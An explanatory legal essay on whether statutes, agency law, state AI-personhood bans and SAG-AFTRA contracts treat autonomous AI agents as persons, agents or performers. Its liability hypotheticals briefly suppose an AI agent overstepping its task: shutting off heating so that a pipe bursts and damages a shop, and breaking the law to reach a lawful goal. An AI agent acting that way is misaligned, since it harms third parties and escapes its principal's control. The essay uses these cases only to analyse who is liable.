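# Legal definitions of a human worker or natural person and how they apply to autonomous AI agents

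## Natural persons, legal persons and AI agents

A legal person is anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. Lawmakers usually write "natural person" or "individual" when they mean only human beings. Statutes, contracts and union agreements use these terms, and narrower ones such as "author", "employee" and "performer", to assign rights, duties and protections. Most drafters of those texts had in mind a human being or a company run by human beings. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one, now write, perform, buy things and accept terms of service. Judges, legislators and unions have to work out which of the existing terms apply to AI agents.

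### Persons and individuals

Companies are legal persons because lawmakers found it useful to treat them so. A company lets many people pool their money, limits what each can lose, and gives anyone it harms an entity to sue, as Kalantry explains in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025). Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, said of corporate personhood in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*: "We do that because it advances social goals." Lawmakers can grant legal personhood in parts, so a company can own land and sign a lease but cannot vote or marry. Humans have not always had equal rights as legal persons either. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer whom SAN also interviewed, pointed out that women and people of color long had fewer such rights than white men with property.

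So being non-human does not by itself rule out legal personhood for an AI agent. AI agents lack that status because nobody has granted it to them. Kalantry knew of no court that had done so, and Idaho, Utah and some other states have passed statutes to prevent it.

In the United States, the first section of the U.S. Code, known as the Dictionary Act, defines "person" for every federal statute "unless the context indicates otherwise". The definition includes "corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships, societies, and joint stock companies, as well as individuals", but does not mention software. Congress broadened this clause in 1948 and has not changed it since.

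"Individual" is a narrower term than "person". The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows a lawsuit against "an individual" who tortures or kills someone under the authority of a foreign nation. The relatives of Azzam Rahim, a naturalized US citizen, sued the Palestinian Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization under the Act. According to their complaint, Palestinian Authority intelligence officers arrested Rahim on a visit to the West Bank in 1995, then tortured and killed him. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority*, Justice Sotomayor (2012) held for a unanimous Supreme Court that the suit could not go ahead because an organization is not an individual.

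Congress had not defined "individual", so Sotomayor started from its ordinary meaning, which the Oxford English Dictionary gives as "a human being, a person". She also cited the Dictionary Act, where the phrase "as well as" sets individuals apart from organizations. The key sentence of the torture statute uses "individual" five times, four of them referring to the victim, and only a human being can be a victim of torture. The drafting history also supported this reading, because an early version of the bill used "person" and a sponsor proposed the change "to make it clear we are applying it to individuals and not to corporations".

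The relatives had offered another dictionary sense, in which an individual is any single being or thing. That is about the only sense in which software could be an individual, and Sotomayor found it an awkward fit. Her ruling does not cover every statute, because Congress can give the word a wider meaning and has done so at least once, in a tax provision. The Court itself read the word more widely in a 1998 case because the narrow reading would have produced an absurd result.

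The relatives pointed out that this choice of word made it harder for victims to recover damages, because they often cannot name the men who hurt them, and those men often cannot pay. The Court heard that only two plaintiffs had ever recovered money from a natural person under the statute, one of them after the defendant won a state lottery. Sotomayor acknowledged the problem and left it to Congress.

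### How a statutory definition works

Whether a statutory definition is exhaustive can depend on its verb. According to *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for the House of Representatives, "means" is exclusive and "includes" is not. If "X" means A, B and C, then D is excluded, but if "X" includes A, B and C, then D may be covered as well. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to statutory revision* (2013) likewise makes a list that follows "includes" "illustrative and not exhaustive".

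The argument that an AI agent is a "person" under the Dictionary Act is weak. The Act uses the word "include", so its list is open and could in theory cover AI agents. But judges usually read an open list as covering only things of the same kind as those it names, and everything on this list is a human being or an organization of human beings.

A statutory definition overrides a word's everyday meaning, sometimes completely. In Canada's Criminal Code, "cattle" includes "any horse, mule, ass, pig, sheep or goat". The Department of Justice Canada cites this definition to drafters as an example to avoid, but it is still the law. A legislature could likewise define "employee" in a single line to include or exclude AI agents, whatever the word ordinarily means.

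When a statute doesn't define a word, judges have to decide what people ordinarily mean by it and which period's usage counts. Sotomayor cited dictionaries from 1986 to 1989, just before Congress passed the torture statute. A judge who takes the same approach to an old statute containing the word "performer" or "assistant" will give little weight to the fact that people now use it for software.

The House guide also lists questions for a drafter to settle before writing, including whether a policy that applies to individuals should apply to corporations too. The June 2026 revision of the list has no such question about software.

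### Status and function

Some definitions are by status, meaning they depend on what a thing is. Examples are "natural person" and "individual" as the Court read it in *Mohamad*. Idaho's abortion statute, which Kalantry quotes, has an even clearer example, defining a fetus as "an individual organism of the species Homo sapiens". No program can meet that definition, however well it writes or negotiates.

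Other definitions are functional, meaning they depend on what a thing does, can do or appears to be. The same Congress that passed the torture statute also gave American victims of international terrorism a right to sue, and in that law it defined "person" to cover any individual or entity "capable of holding a legal or beneficial interest in property". This test doesn't require a human body, but it isn't purely functional either, since a thing can hold property only if another legal rule allows it. If such a rule let an AI agent hold property, the agent would be a "person" under the terrorism statute without Congress having to amend it.

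A test of status is easy to apply, hard to evade, and still works as machines improve. Its weakness is that when a machine takes over work that humans used to do, the rules that applied to the human worker do not apply to the machine. A test of function avoids this problem, but it covers anything that does the work, including things the legislature never imagined. Neither test is better in general. Status is clearly the right test for a rule about torture victims, since what matters is that somebody suffers. The argument for function is stronger for a rule that protects the customers of a service, because their loss may be the same whoever or whatever provided it.

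### AI agents and agents in law

A language model like the original ChatGPT produces text when prompted. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that takes an open-ended goal, such as market research, draws up a plan, and carries it out with search engines, spreadsheets and other tools under limited human oversight. Older programs also acted on their own, for example by trading shares or crawling the web, but an engineer could in principle list everything they might do. Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) points out that no such list exists for an agent built on a language model.

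"Agent" has a much older meaning in law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) come from a summary of court-made law that American judges often follow. They define agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own. In return, the agent gets the power to bind the principal.

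The extent of that power depends on what the agent could reasonably believe. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer tells an assistant that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by a $150 courier, although a $75 service was available. The employer must pay because a reasonable assistant would have thought the instruction covered the expense. Agency law also protects the other party to a deal. An agent who signs a contract without revealing that they represent a principal becomes personally liable on it.

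Computer scientists define an agent by what it does. Kolt quotes the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as "just something that acts". In law, an agent must be a person. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and is for now an instrumentality, or tool, of whoever uses it. Contract statutes use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review, but this term also refers to a tool.

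Kolt calls this the apparent consensus, then shows that its support is weaker than it appears. The comment describes programs as instrumentalities only "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later, and it cites a single article in support, though scholars had already published the opposite view. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law is made for actors with intelligence and discretion who sometimes depart from their instructions, a description that fits AI agents fairly well. Anthony Bellia argues, by contrast, that a relationship between a principal and a bot would not be recognizable as agency. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as programs become more autonomous.

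Simon Chesterman's objection to that scale is the hardest to answer. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority. This is tolerable with a human agent, because the injured party can hold the agent liable instead, but with a program there is nobody else to hold liable. The problem will arise more often the more independently the program behaves, so agency law would help least in the most important cases.

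Desai and Riedl reach a similar conclusion on different grounds. They argue that software cannot consent to an agency relationship and is not deterred by the penalties that keep human agents honest (lost pay, damages, prosecution). *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on the American doctrine, adds that the principal is hard to identify. The company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does, while agency law is built around one principal and one agent. Under present law, the Restatement's position that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense is the safer reading, and calling software an "agent" does not determine who is bound by what it does.

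### Three ways a definition can fail

**A defendant's exchanges with an AI model can fall outside attorney-client privilege because the model is not an attorney.** In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors see what Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, had written about his case to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The exchanges were not protected even though Heppner had used information from his lawyers in them and had passed the results on to his lawyers. The law firm Debevoise explains in *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) that the privilege covers communication with an attorney, and Claude is not one. An attorney owes a client duties and can lose a license for breaking them, so if the privilege exists to protect that relationship, it makes sense to limit it to attorneys. But a defendant who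 types to an AI model the same worries he would have told a lawyer still loses the protection.

Texas's general definition of "person", which FindLaw reproduces, ends with "any other legal entity", so it would unintentionally cover a company that makes every decision by software, on the same terms as any other company. This follows from the wording, not from a decided case. Drafters who broaden a term to preserve a protection run the same risk, because wording broad enough to cover the machine they have in mind will usually cover others.

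**The law recognizes what an AI agent does, but it is unclear who is liable for it.** In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot, a much simpler system than an AI agent, wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. The airline refused his claim and argued, in the words of the British Columbia tribunal that heard the case, that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected this defense in 2024. The case was easy because one company owned the website and stood to gain from the chatbot. An AI agent may have a developer, a host and a user who each blame another, and Kalantry notes that the rules do not yet settle which of them is liable when. In California, a defendant can no longer answer a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but a court must still decide which defendant should pay.

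## Statutes that exclude AI from the word "person"

Four US states have passed laws that exclude AI from the definition of a person: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, who oppose such legislation, report in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states since 2022. Some of these laws and bills only exclude AI from the word "person". The longer bills, in Ohio and Missouri, also declare AI systems nonsentient (unable to feel), bar them from roles such as spouse and property owner, and make people liable for the harm that AI systems cause. The liability clauses would change the law most, and they would work almost as well without the other provisions.

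### The four laws

Representative Tammy Nichols introduced Idaho's law in February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, in response to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and animals (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, a study of the Idaho and Utah laws). When a colleague asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking personhood for such things, Nichols answered that nobody was and that the bill was "proactive". The first draft denied personhood to "animals", which include human beings, and to "inanimate objects", which arguably include companies. A week later, Nichols returned with a version that specified "nonhuman animals" and protected any company or other entity that Idaho recognized as a legal person before July 1, 2022. Under the final text, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment "shall not be granted personhood" in Idaho, but the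 text does not define personhood.

The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) provides that a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood ..." eleven things, among them AI, land, weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts, state agencies, local governments and the legislature. The statute defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of a human being or of any other legal person.

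That definition leaves a gap, because lawmakers can grant personhood in parts. If a later Utah statute let an AI agent hold a bank account and do nothing else, it is unclear whether that one right would amount to "the legal rights and obligations" of a person. Liebman reads the statute broadly, as denying AI the rights and duties of both human beings and companies. But at a hearing on the bill, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that Utah could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person, which supports a narrower reading.

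The first draft of North Dakota's bill would have denied AI personhood "or any right personhood entails" and ranked an individual's rights above those of corporations. Legislators then replaced the whole text with a definition. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* defines "person" as an individual, organization, government, political subdivision or government agency, and expressly excludes AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment.

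North Dakota's exclusion of AI from "person" is much weaker than a ban. The state code, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, applies its definitions "unless the context otherwise requires or unless otherwise defined", so any other North Dakota statute can define "person" to include AI. The exclusion also adds little. The definition uses "means", which limits "person" to what is listed, so AI was already left out.

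Tennessee also settled for a definition of "person" that excludes AI. LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) shows that the bill as filed said "person" "includes" the companies it listed. That wording left the list open, so excluding AI ruled out at least a theoretical argument that AI could be a person. The sponsors also wanted to define "life" and "natural person", the latter as a living member of the species homo sapiens. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate cut both definitions on April 6, 2026, and kept only the rule that "person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or "any type of machine". The bill became law later that month as Public Chapter 781, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, although some commentators still described it as pending in June. Some accounts treat a similar Washington bill as law, but Alexander and Caviola did not find it among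 the enacted laws in September.

### The newer bills

Ohio Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* in September 2025. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", is nearly identical to it in most places. Another Missouri bill instead copies Utah's list of eleven things, including atmospheric gases.

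Neither state has enacted its bill. Trau reported in November that Ohio legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

| Text | Status | Effect on the word "person" | Declares AI nonsentient | Bars AI from roles | Assigns liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | Law | Bans personhood for AI | No | No | No |
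| North Dakota (2023) | Law | Excludes AI by default | No | No | No |
| Utah (2024) | Law | Bans government bodies from granting or recognizing it | No | No | No |
| Tennessee (2026) | Law | Excludes AI by definition | No | No | No |
| Ohio H.B. 469 | Not enacted | Excludes AI and bans personhood | Yes | Spouse, company officer, property owner | Yes |
| Missouri H.B. 1746 | Not enacted | Excludes AI and bans personhood | Yes | Spouse, company officer, property owner | Yes |
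| Oklahoma H.B. 3546 | Passed the House only | Bans personhood for AI | No | No | No |

Oklahoma's House passed its short bill 94 to 2 on March 23, 2026, according to PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026). The bill reached the Senate's list for floor debate in April, and BillTrack50 (2026) shows no later action. The idea has also gained support from Democrats. In the Idaho and Utah votes Liebman counted, Republicans favored the laws 162 to 5 and Democrats opposed them 34 to 3. But Oklahoma's bill had a Democratic cosponsor, and in September 2026 a Democrat, Representative Adrielle Camuel, announced Kentucky's proposal. It would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

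### A burst pipe under Ohio's text

Suppose a landlord in Columbus uses an AI agent to heat a building as cheaply as possible. A software vendor sells the agent, which runs on an AI laboratory's model. One January night the agent turns off the heating in some empty apartments. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the stock of the shop below. The shopkeeper wants compensation.

Under present law she cannot sue the agent, because software is not a legal person. She can sue the landlord for negligence if she can prove he failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by never setting a minimum temperature. She might also sue the vendor over a defective product, though Alexander and Caviola note that the law has not settled whether AI is a product, a service or something else.

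Several of the bill's clauses would not change her position. One voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable, which only confirms that suing the agent would not help her. Another provides that developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects "consistent with principles of product liability", which mostly restates existing principles.

The main change is a clause that makes any direct or indirect harm from an AI system's operation, output or recommendation "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed" it, even if the system was misused. The clause does not mention carelessness. On a literal reading, the landlord pays even if he took every sensible precaution, and the shopkeeper no longer has to prove negligence. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written by an attorney on the legislature's staff, summarizes the bill as holding users liable for harm caused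 by the system, which fits the literal reading.

The next section of the bill supports the opposite reading. It provides that an owner who fails to supervise an AI system "may" be negligent, which would be pointless if owners were already liable for all harm regardless of fault. A judge could therefore decide that the harm clause only identifies who must answer the claim, and that the shopkeeper still has to prove carelessness. The drafters could have settled this question, the most important in the case, with a few words.

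The bill also leaves some doubt about which defendant is the "owner". It defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system, which could describe the laboratory, the vendor and the landlord. The phrase "directed or employed" suggests the landlord, but a vendor that runs the agent on its own servers might also be said to employ it. The property clause is even less precise. If the agent pays the gas bills from an account it controls, the money in that account belongs to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation", and a different company may be responsible for each.

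If the vendor has no money, the shopkeeper may want to recover money from its parent company. Under Ohio's bill, the parent is not liable for violations unless she proves that someone deliberately underfunded the vendor, that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself. Missouri's bill lists the same three situations as grounds on which a court "may" hold a parent liable. Ohio's version instead gives parent companies a defense with exceptions, which is an odd choice for a bill meant to keep companies from escaping responsibility.

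Ohio's bill would also create a duty to notify "the relevant authorities" of major property damage. It does not name the authorities or set a penalty for failing to notify them.

The shopkeeper's claim does not depend on whether the agent has feelings, so the nonsentience clause would not affect the outcome. The ban on AI spouses would not affect it either.

The bill's definition of AI causes more trouble than its definition of "person". It covers any software that simulates "humanlike cognitive functions", including problem solving, even if the program follows fixed rules. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, ask whether people with bionic limbs or AI-driven brain implants could still marry. That worry seems overdone, since someone with an implant remains a natural person. The broad definition matters more in the harm clause. Read literally,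 the clause would make a doctor who reasonably follows the advice of an ordinary diagnostic program liable for any harm that followed, because the doctor is a user who employed an AI system.

### Liability rules without the personhood clause

If Ohio's legislators deleted the sections on personhood and sentience, the shopkeeper's case would come out the same way, because the landlord would still be responsible under the harm clause. California already has a rule that bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, and it does not depend on a declaration about what AI is.

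Idaho's law, by contrast, excludes AI from personhood but has no liability clause. If the pipe burst in Boise, the shopkeeper would have to prove negligence, as she would have before 2022. The law would stop the landlord from arguing that the agent is a legal person who should pay instead of him, but he would have lost that argument without the law.

The exclusion would matter if a court or legislature were otherwise ready to treat an AI agent as a person. In many states a jury can divide fault among several wrongdoers, including some who are not in court, and each share assigned to someone else can reduce what the defendant pays. A defendant could then ask the jury to put 60 percent of the blame on the agent, and the plaintiff might never collect that part. Ohio's clause that an AI system cannot bear liability would prevent this without any declaration about personhood. Missouri's bill is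 less carefully drafted. It voids any attempt to shift blame "solely" onto an AI system, which leaves room for a defendant to try shifting only some of it, although another sentence says an AI system cannot bear fault at all.

Kentucky's proposal applies the same idea to crime. In *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, Buczek (2026) says it targets people who use AI to commit crimes. Criminal law already covers anyone who deliberately uses a tool to commit a crime, so this part of the proposal mostly restates existing law. A harder case is a user who gives an agent a lawful goal and does not foresee that the agent will break the law to reach it. This user has no criminal intent, even if the law says AI is not a person.

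### Whether the laws are premature

Supporters mostly argue that these bills keep people accountable for what AI does. Claggett's stated aim is to stop people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defense, according to AI Humanist's *What is a person?* Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said it would keep anyone from using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) respond to the objection that companies are persons too, arguing that a company, unlike an AI system, has human beings behind it who can be held to account.

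This argument is a convincing defense of liability rules but a weaker defense of the personhood clause, because a legislature could abolish the "AI did it" excuse without that clause. The better argument for the clause is about what could happen if agents could someday own property and owe debts. The landlord might then have the agent run the heating in its own name, with $500 in its account, and the shopkeeper could collect only $500 on a judgment. Alexander and Caviola concede that personhood could reduce human accountability and help a rogue AI accumulate wealth. They also point out that a company could copy an agent many times, so letting AI agents vote could give the company a bloc of voters.

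Critics reply that nobody is about to grant such rights. The main legal effect of the laws is to stop judges from recognizing AI as a person, and judges show little interest in doing so. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of US decisions that found little judicial support for extending legal personality. Liebman adds that courts in animal cases have repeatedly left the question to legislatures. Supporters can answer that a ban is easier to pass before any company depends on AI having legal personhood. That is a fair reason to act early, but it does not explain why Idaho's legislators passed their bill under an emergency provision.

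Some scholars think that AI personhood could increase accountability. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work Alexander and Caviola discuss, argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose. An agent would need money and computing power to pursue its own goals, and a court could take these away. The agent would not have to be conscious for this to work, since companies pay fines without being conscious. But fines influence a company through people who fear losing money or going to prison. Alexander and Caviola accept that it is unknown whether fines would influence an AI agent, and they do not think today's language models should be persons. They object to a total ban because it also rules out narrow experiments that might answer the question.

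The sentience clauses are harder to defend because scientists disagree about whether AI can be conscious. Ohio's bill declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state" and adds that no AI system shall be considered conscious or self-aware. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes some researchers as holding that the mind is a kind of computation that could in principle run on any hardware, and others as holding that feelings require a living brain. Tony Rost, who argues against the bills in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some inner experience within a decade. He also says that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness.

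Claggett bases his claim that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient" on the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. On this view, personhood depends on being human, whatever a machine can do. Idaho and Utah laws that protect the unborn follow a similar principle, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out.

Ohio could treat AI as nonsentient as a legal fiction, without making a claim about its mind, just as Canada's Criminal Code can count a pig as cattle without making a mistake about biology. But a legal fiction needs a purpose, and the bill's other clauses already serve any purpose this one has. Alexander and Simon point out that the law prevents people from marrying animals without declaring that animals have no feelings. They contrast the Ohio bill with the model statute on brain death, which relies on scientific indicators that experts review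 and update. Under Ohio's bill, no test result could count as evidence that an AI system is sentient. The clause could also become an obstacle if legislators or judges later wanted to protect an AI system from cruelty.

Rost objects that none of these laws contains a procedure for scientific review or a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless legislators renewed it. He overstates the point when he writes that every such law closes the question permanently, since a majority can repeal an ordinary statute. Even Utah's ban on its own legislature recognizing AI as a person cannot bind a later legislature, and North Dakota's definition does not apply where another statute defines the word differently.

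Critics can still reply that repeal is slow and that a law can discourage inquiry without forbidding it. Rost's example is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred a US health agency from using its funds to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96 percent. Rost admits that the comparison is loose, since the AI laws do not restrict research funding.

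He proposes modest remedies. Oklahoma could have let its ban expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or required them to reconsider it if the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the understanding of AI minds had materially changed. Britain has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. Supporters would lose little from a ten-year limit, because the ban would apply in the meantime and liability rules could be permanent.

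No court has yet ruled on whether such a ban is valid. The *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) from the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that seeks legal rights for animals, challenged Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional, in part because it restricts what judges may recognize. The trial court dismissed the case in May 2025, finding that it was not a dispute the court could decide.

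## Performers in union contracts and statutes

In September 2025 the producer Eline Van der Velden introduced Tilly Norwood, a photorealistic young woman made with generative AI, and promoted it to the film industry as an actress. The union SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 American actors and other performers, according to mxdwn, responded that it was a computer-generated character and not an actor. The state laws on AI personhood do not affect this dispute, because a studio can put a character in a film whether or not it is a legal person. The studio, and the actor who might otherwise have had the part, are affected by whether the contracts and statutes about "performers" apply when software fills a role.

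The main texts for American film and television are collective bargaining agreements, which are contracts between a union and employers that set terms for everyone who does the covered work. SAG-AFTRA has separate agreements for film and television drama, animation, network shows, commercials and video games. Some state that the covered workers are human, some define an artificial character and impose duties on any producer who uses one, and a few do both.

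### Agreements that cover "only humans"

The plainest wording is in the 2024 update to the Network Code, the agreement for soap operas, talk shows, variety shows and game shows. In the memorandum that SAG-AFTRA (2024) signed with ABC, CBS, NBC and other producers, the parties acknowledge that the categories of people the Code covers "include only humans", and repeat this for background actors, stand-ins and dance-ins. The word "only" closes a list that "include" would normally leave open. The animation agreements have a similar clause for "voice actor". The union's summary for its members, SAG-AFTRA's *Referendum Booklet Television Animation Agreements 2023* (2024), lists that clause among the gains. SAG-AFTRA also negotiated it into its agreement with Nickelodeon.

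If a game show used Tilly Norwood as its announcer, the producer would owe no program fee for it and no health or pension contributions. The Code covers announcers, but under this clause Tilly Norwood isn't one. The clause also doesn't require the producer to hire a human announcer instead. Taken alone, it therefore lets a producer save money by using the software.

The clause helps more where another provision depends on hiring a certain number of people. Film producers must hire a set number of background actors on union terms before they can hire others more cheaply, and the film agreement forbids them to use digital replicas in place of those hires. If "background actor" means a human, a producer cannot count a generated extra toward that number. The clause would also still exclude software if the ordinary meaning of "performer" changed. Headlines already call Tilly Norwood an "AI actress",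 and an arbitrator (the private judge who decides disputes under these contracts) might someday find that the word includes software in ordinary speech.

The 2023 film and television agreement had no such clause. Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union to include one, complained in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA's contract's AI language* that the writers and directors had both obtained a human definition and the actors had not. Her complaint is fair, but the clause would have done little for an actor who lost a part to an AI-generated character such as Tilly Norwood. That actor needs a rule on giving parts to artificial characters. SAG-AFTRA and the networks seem to have recognized this, since their 2024 memorandum has both the "only humans" clause and a rule about artificial characters, taken almost word for word from the film agreement.

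### The four elements of a "Synthetic Performer"

That rule comes from SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. The agreement ended the 2023 actors' strike and ran until June 30, 2026. It defines a Synthetic Performer as a digitally created asset that meets four conditions:

1. The producer intends it to create, and it does create, the clear impression of a natural performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer".
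2. No natural person supplies its voice.
3. It is not a digital replica, which is a computer-made copy of the voice or likeness of a real performer.
4. No natural performer has an employment arrangement for the film in the role that the asset plays.

The section applies to generative AI, which the agreement describes as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them. It excludes older computer graphics and visual effects but covers any technology that fits the description, whatever its name.

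Meeting the definition does not make a character unlawful. If a producer uses a Synthetic Performer in a human role, in place of someone it would otherwise have hired under the agreement, the producer must notify the union and let it bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The union cannot veto the casting. If the producer skips the notice, the union can seek only money in arbitration, so an arbitrator cannot order the producer to cut the character from the film.

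The first condition defines a Synthetic Performer by function. It must be intended to give the clear impression of a natural performer, and it must actually do so. A cartoonish avatar that nobody mistakes for a human is not a Synthetic Performer, however its maker promotes it. Tilly Norwood is a harder case because it looks like a human actor, but its makers announced from the start that it was AI. If a film's credits and posters name "the AI actress Tilly Norwood", a producer could argue on a literal reading that the audience no longer gets a clear impression of a natural performer. An arbitrator would probably reject this argument and consider only how the character appears on screen, because otherwise any studio could avoid the rule by adding a title card that discloses the use of AI.

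The definition also does not depend on how the character got its appearance and movements. SAG-AFTRA objected to Tilly Norwood partly because the software was trained on real performers' work, but a face that blends thousands of actors is not recognizable as any of them. The 2023 agreement only requires producers to meet with the union and discuss payment, "if any", when they use covered performances to train a system that will make Synthetic Performers.

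### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a studio uses the face and body of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character, for a detective and hires a human actress to speak the lines. Under SAG-AFTRA's bulletin *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), a character with a live performer's voice is not a synthetic performer. The voice actress gets union terms, but she may spend only two days in a recording booth, while an actress playing the part on camera would have spent weeks on set. The union gets no notice of this reduction in work and no chance to bargain over it.

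The voice condition sensibly excludes the many computer-animated characters that actors already voice. It works badly for a photorealistic face, because the face is most of what the studio is replacing. If the studio copies a real actress's voice instead of hiring her, the result may count as a digital replica of her, since the agreement's definition covers a recognizable "voice and/or likeness". The studio would then need her consent, and she could bargain over her fee, but still no one would have to bargain over the on-camera part.

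**A face that resembles a real actor.** According to the bulletin, a character created to resemble an actual performer is a digital replica. The contract is narrower. For a performer who isn't working on the film, the asset must be intended to give, and must actually give, the clear impression of an identifiable person.

Read literally, the contract has no rule for an AI-generated character that accidentally resembles a real performer. If Tilly Norwood turns out to look unmistakably like a working actress, but nobody intended the likeness, it is not a replica of her. It is not a Synthetic Performer either, because it is recognizable as an identifiable performer. An arbitrator might infer intention from a close enough likeness. The actress could also sue under state laws on the use of a person's likeness, though she might have to show that the studio used her identity and did not merely make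 a face like hers.

The agreement has a separate rule for copying a performer's facial features. If a producer's prompt includes a performer's name and a facial feature, and the resulting character has that performer's recognizable eyes, nose, mouth or ears, the producer must bargain with the performer and get their consent. The producer then owes the union no notice or payment for the character. If the character combines features from several named performers, the producer must bargain with each of them and get their consent. The rule applies only if the prompt names the performer, so its wording does not cover a producer who uploads a photograph or describes the eyes in detail without naming anyone.

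Under the film agreement, the notice rule does not affect the customary use of digital technology to generate non-human characters, so a producer can create a dragon without giving notice. A robot that looks exactly like a young woman is harder to classify, because the character appears to be a natural performer but the role is arguably not a human one, and the agreement does not define "human role". The animation agreements avoid this question by dropping the phrase. Voice actors often play non-human characters such as fish and teapots, so those agreements require producers to notify the union whenever they use a synthetic voice instead of a voice actor, whatever the character is.

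Suppose a studio hires an actress for one day, records her walking through a few scenes, and generates the rest of the role. If the generated figure looks like her, it is a replica made in connection with her employment, so the studio needs her consent and must pay her for the days she would have worked had she played the rest of the role in person. The agreement gives nearly the same example, a performer hired for one day in a role that would historically have taken a week or more.

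If the generated figure has Tilly Norwood's face instead, the replica rule does not protect the hired performer, because the figure does not portray her. The figure isn't a Synthetic Performer either if she still counts as having an employment arrangement in the role. The union could argue that the arrangement ended with her day's work, since the definition uses the present tense "exists", or that the hire was a sham. If the studio laid the new face over her recorded performance, a separate rule on digital alteration would require her consent. But if the studio used her only as a reference and generated everything afresh, it could reasonably argue that it owed the union no notice.

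The gaps around voice and employment both exist because each condition is all or nothing. Any human contribution, however small compared with the software's, can take the character out of the definition. A drafter could close both gaps by asking whether a human performer gave most of the performance. That test would be harder to apply than a yes-or-no condition, but arbitrators already handle harder questions, including how many days a performer would have worked in scenes that a replica performed instead.

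The wording about replacing someone "who would have been engaged" also lets a producer claim that, without AI, it would have cut the part, and that Tilly Norwood therefore replaced nobody. The union cannot easily disprove a claim about a film that the producer never made.

### The 2026 agreement

SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP reached a new deal on May 2, 2026. SAG-AFTRA members ratified it in a three-week vote, with 91.42 percent in favor and 19.25 percent turnout (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The contract took effect on July 1, 2026 and runs for four years instead of the usual three.

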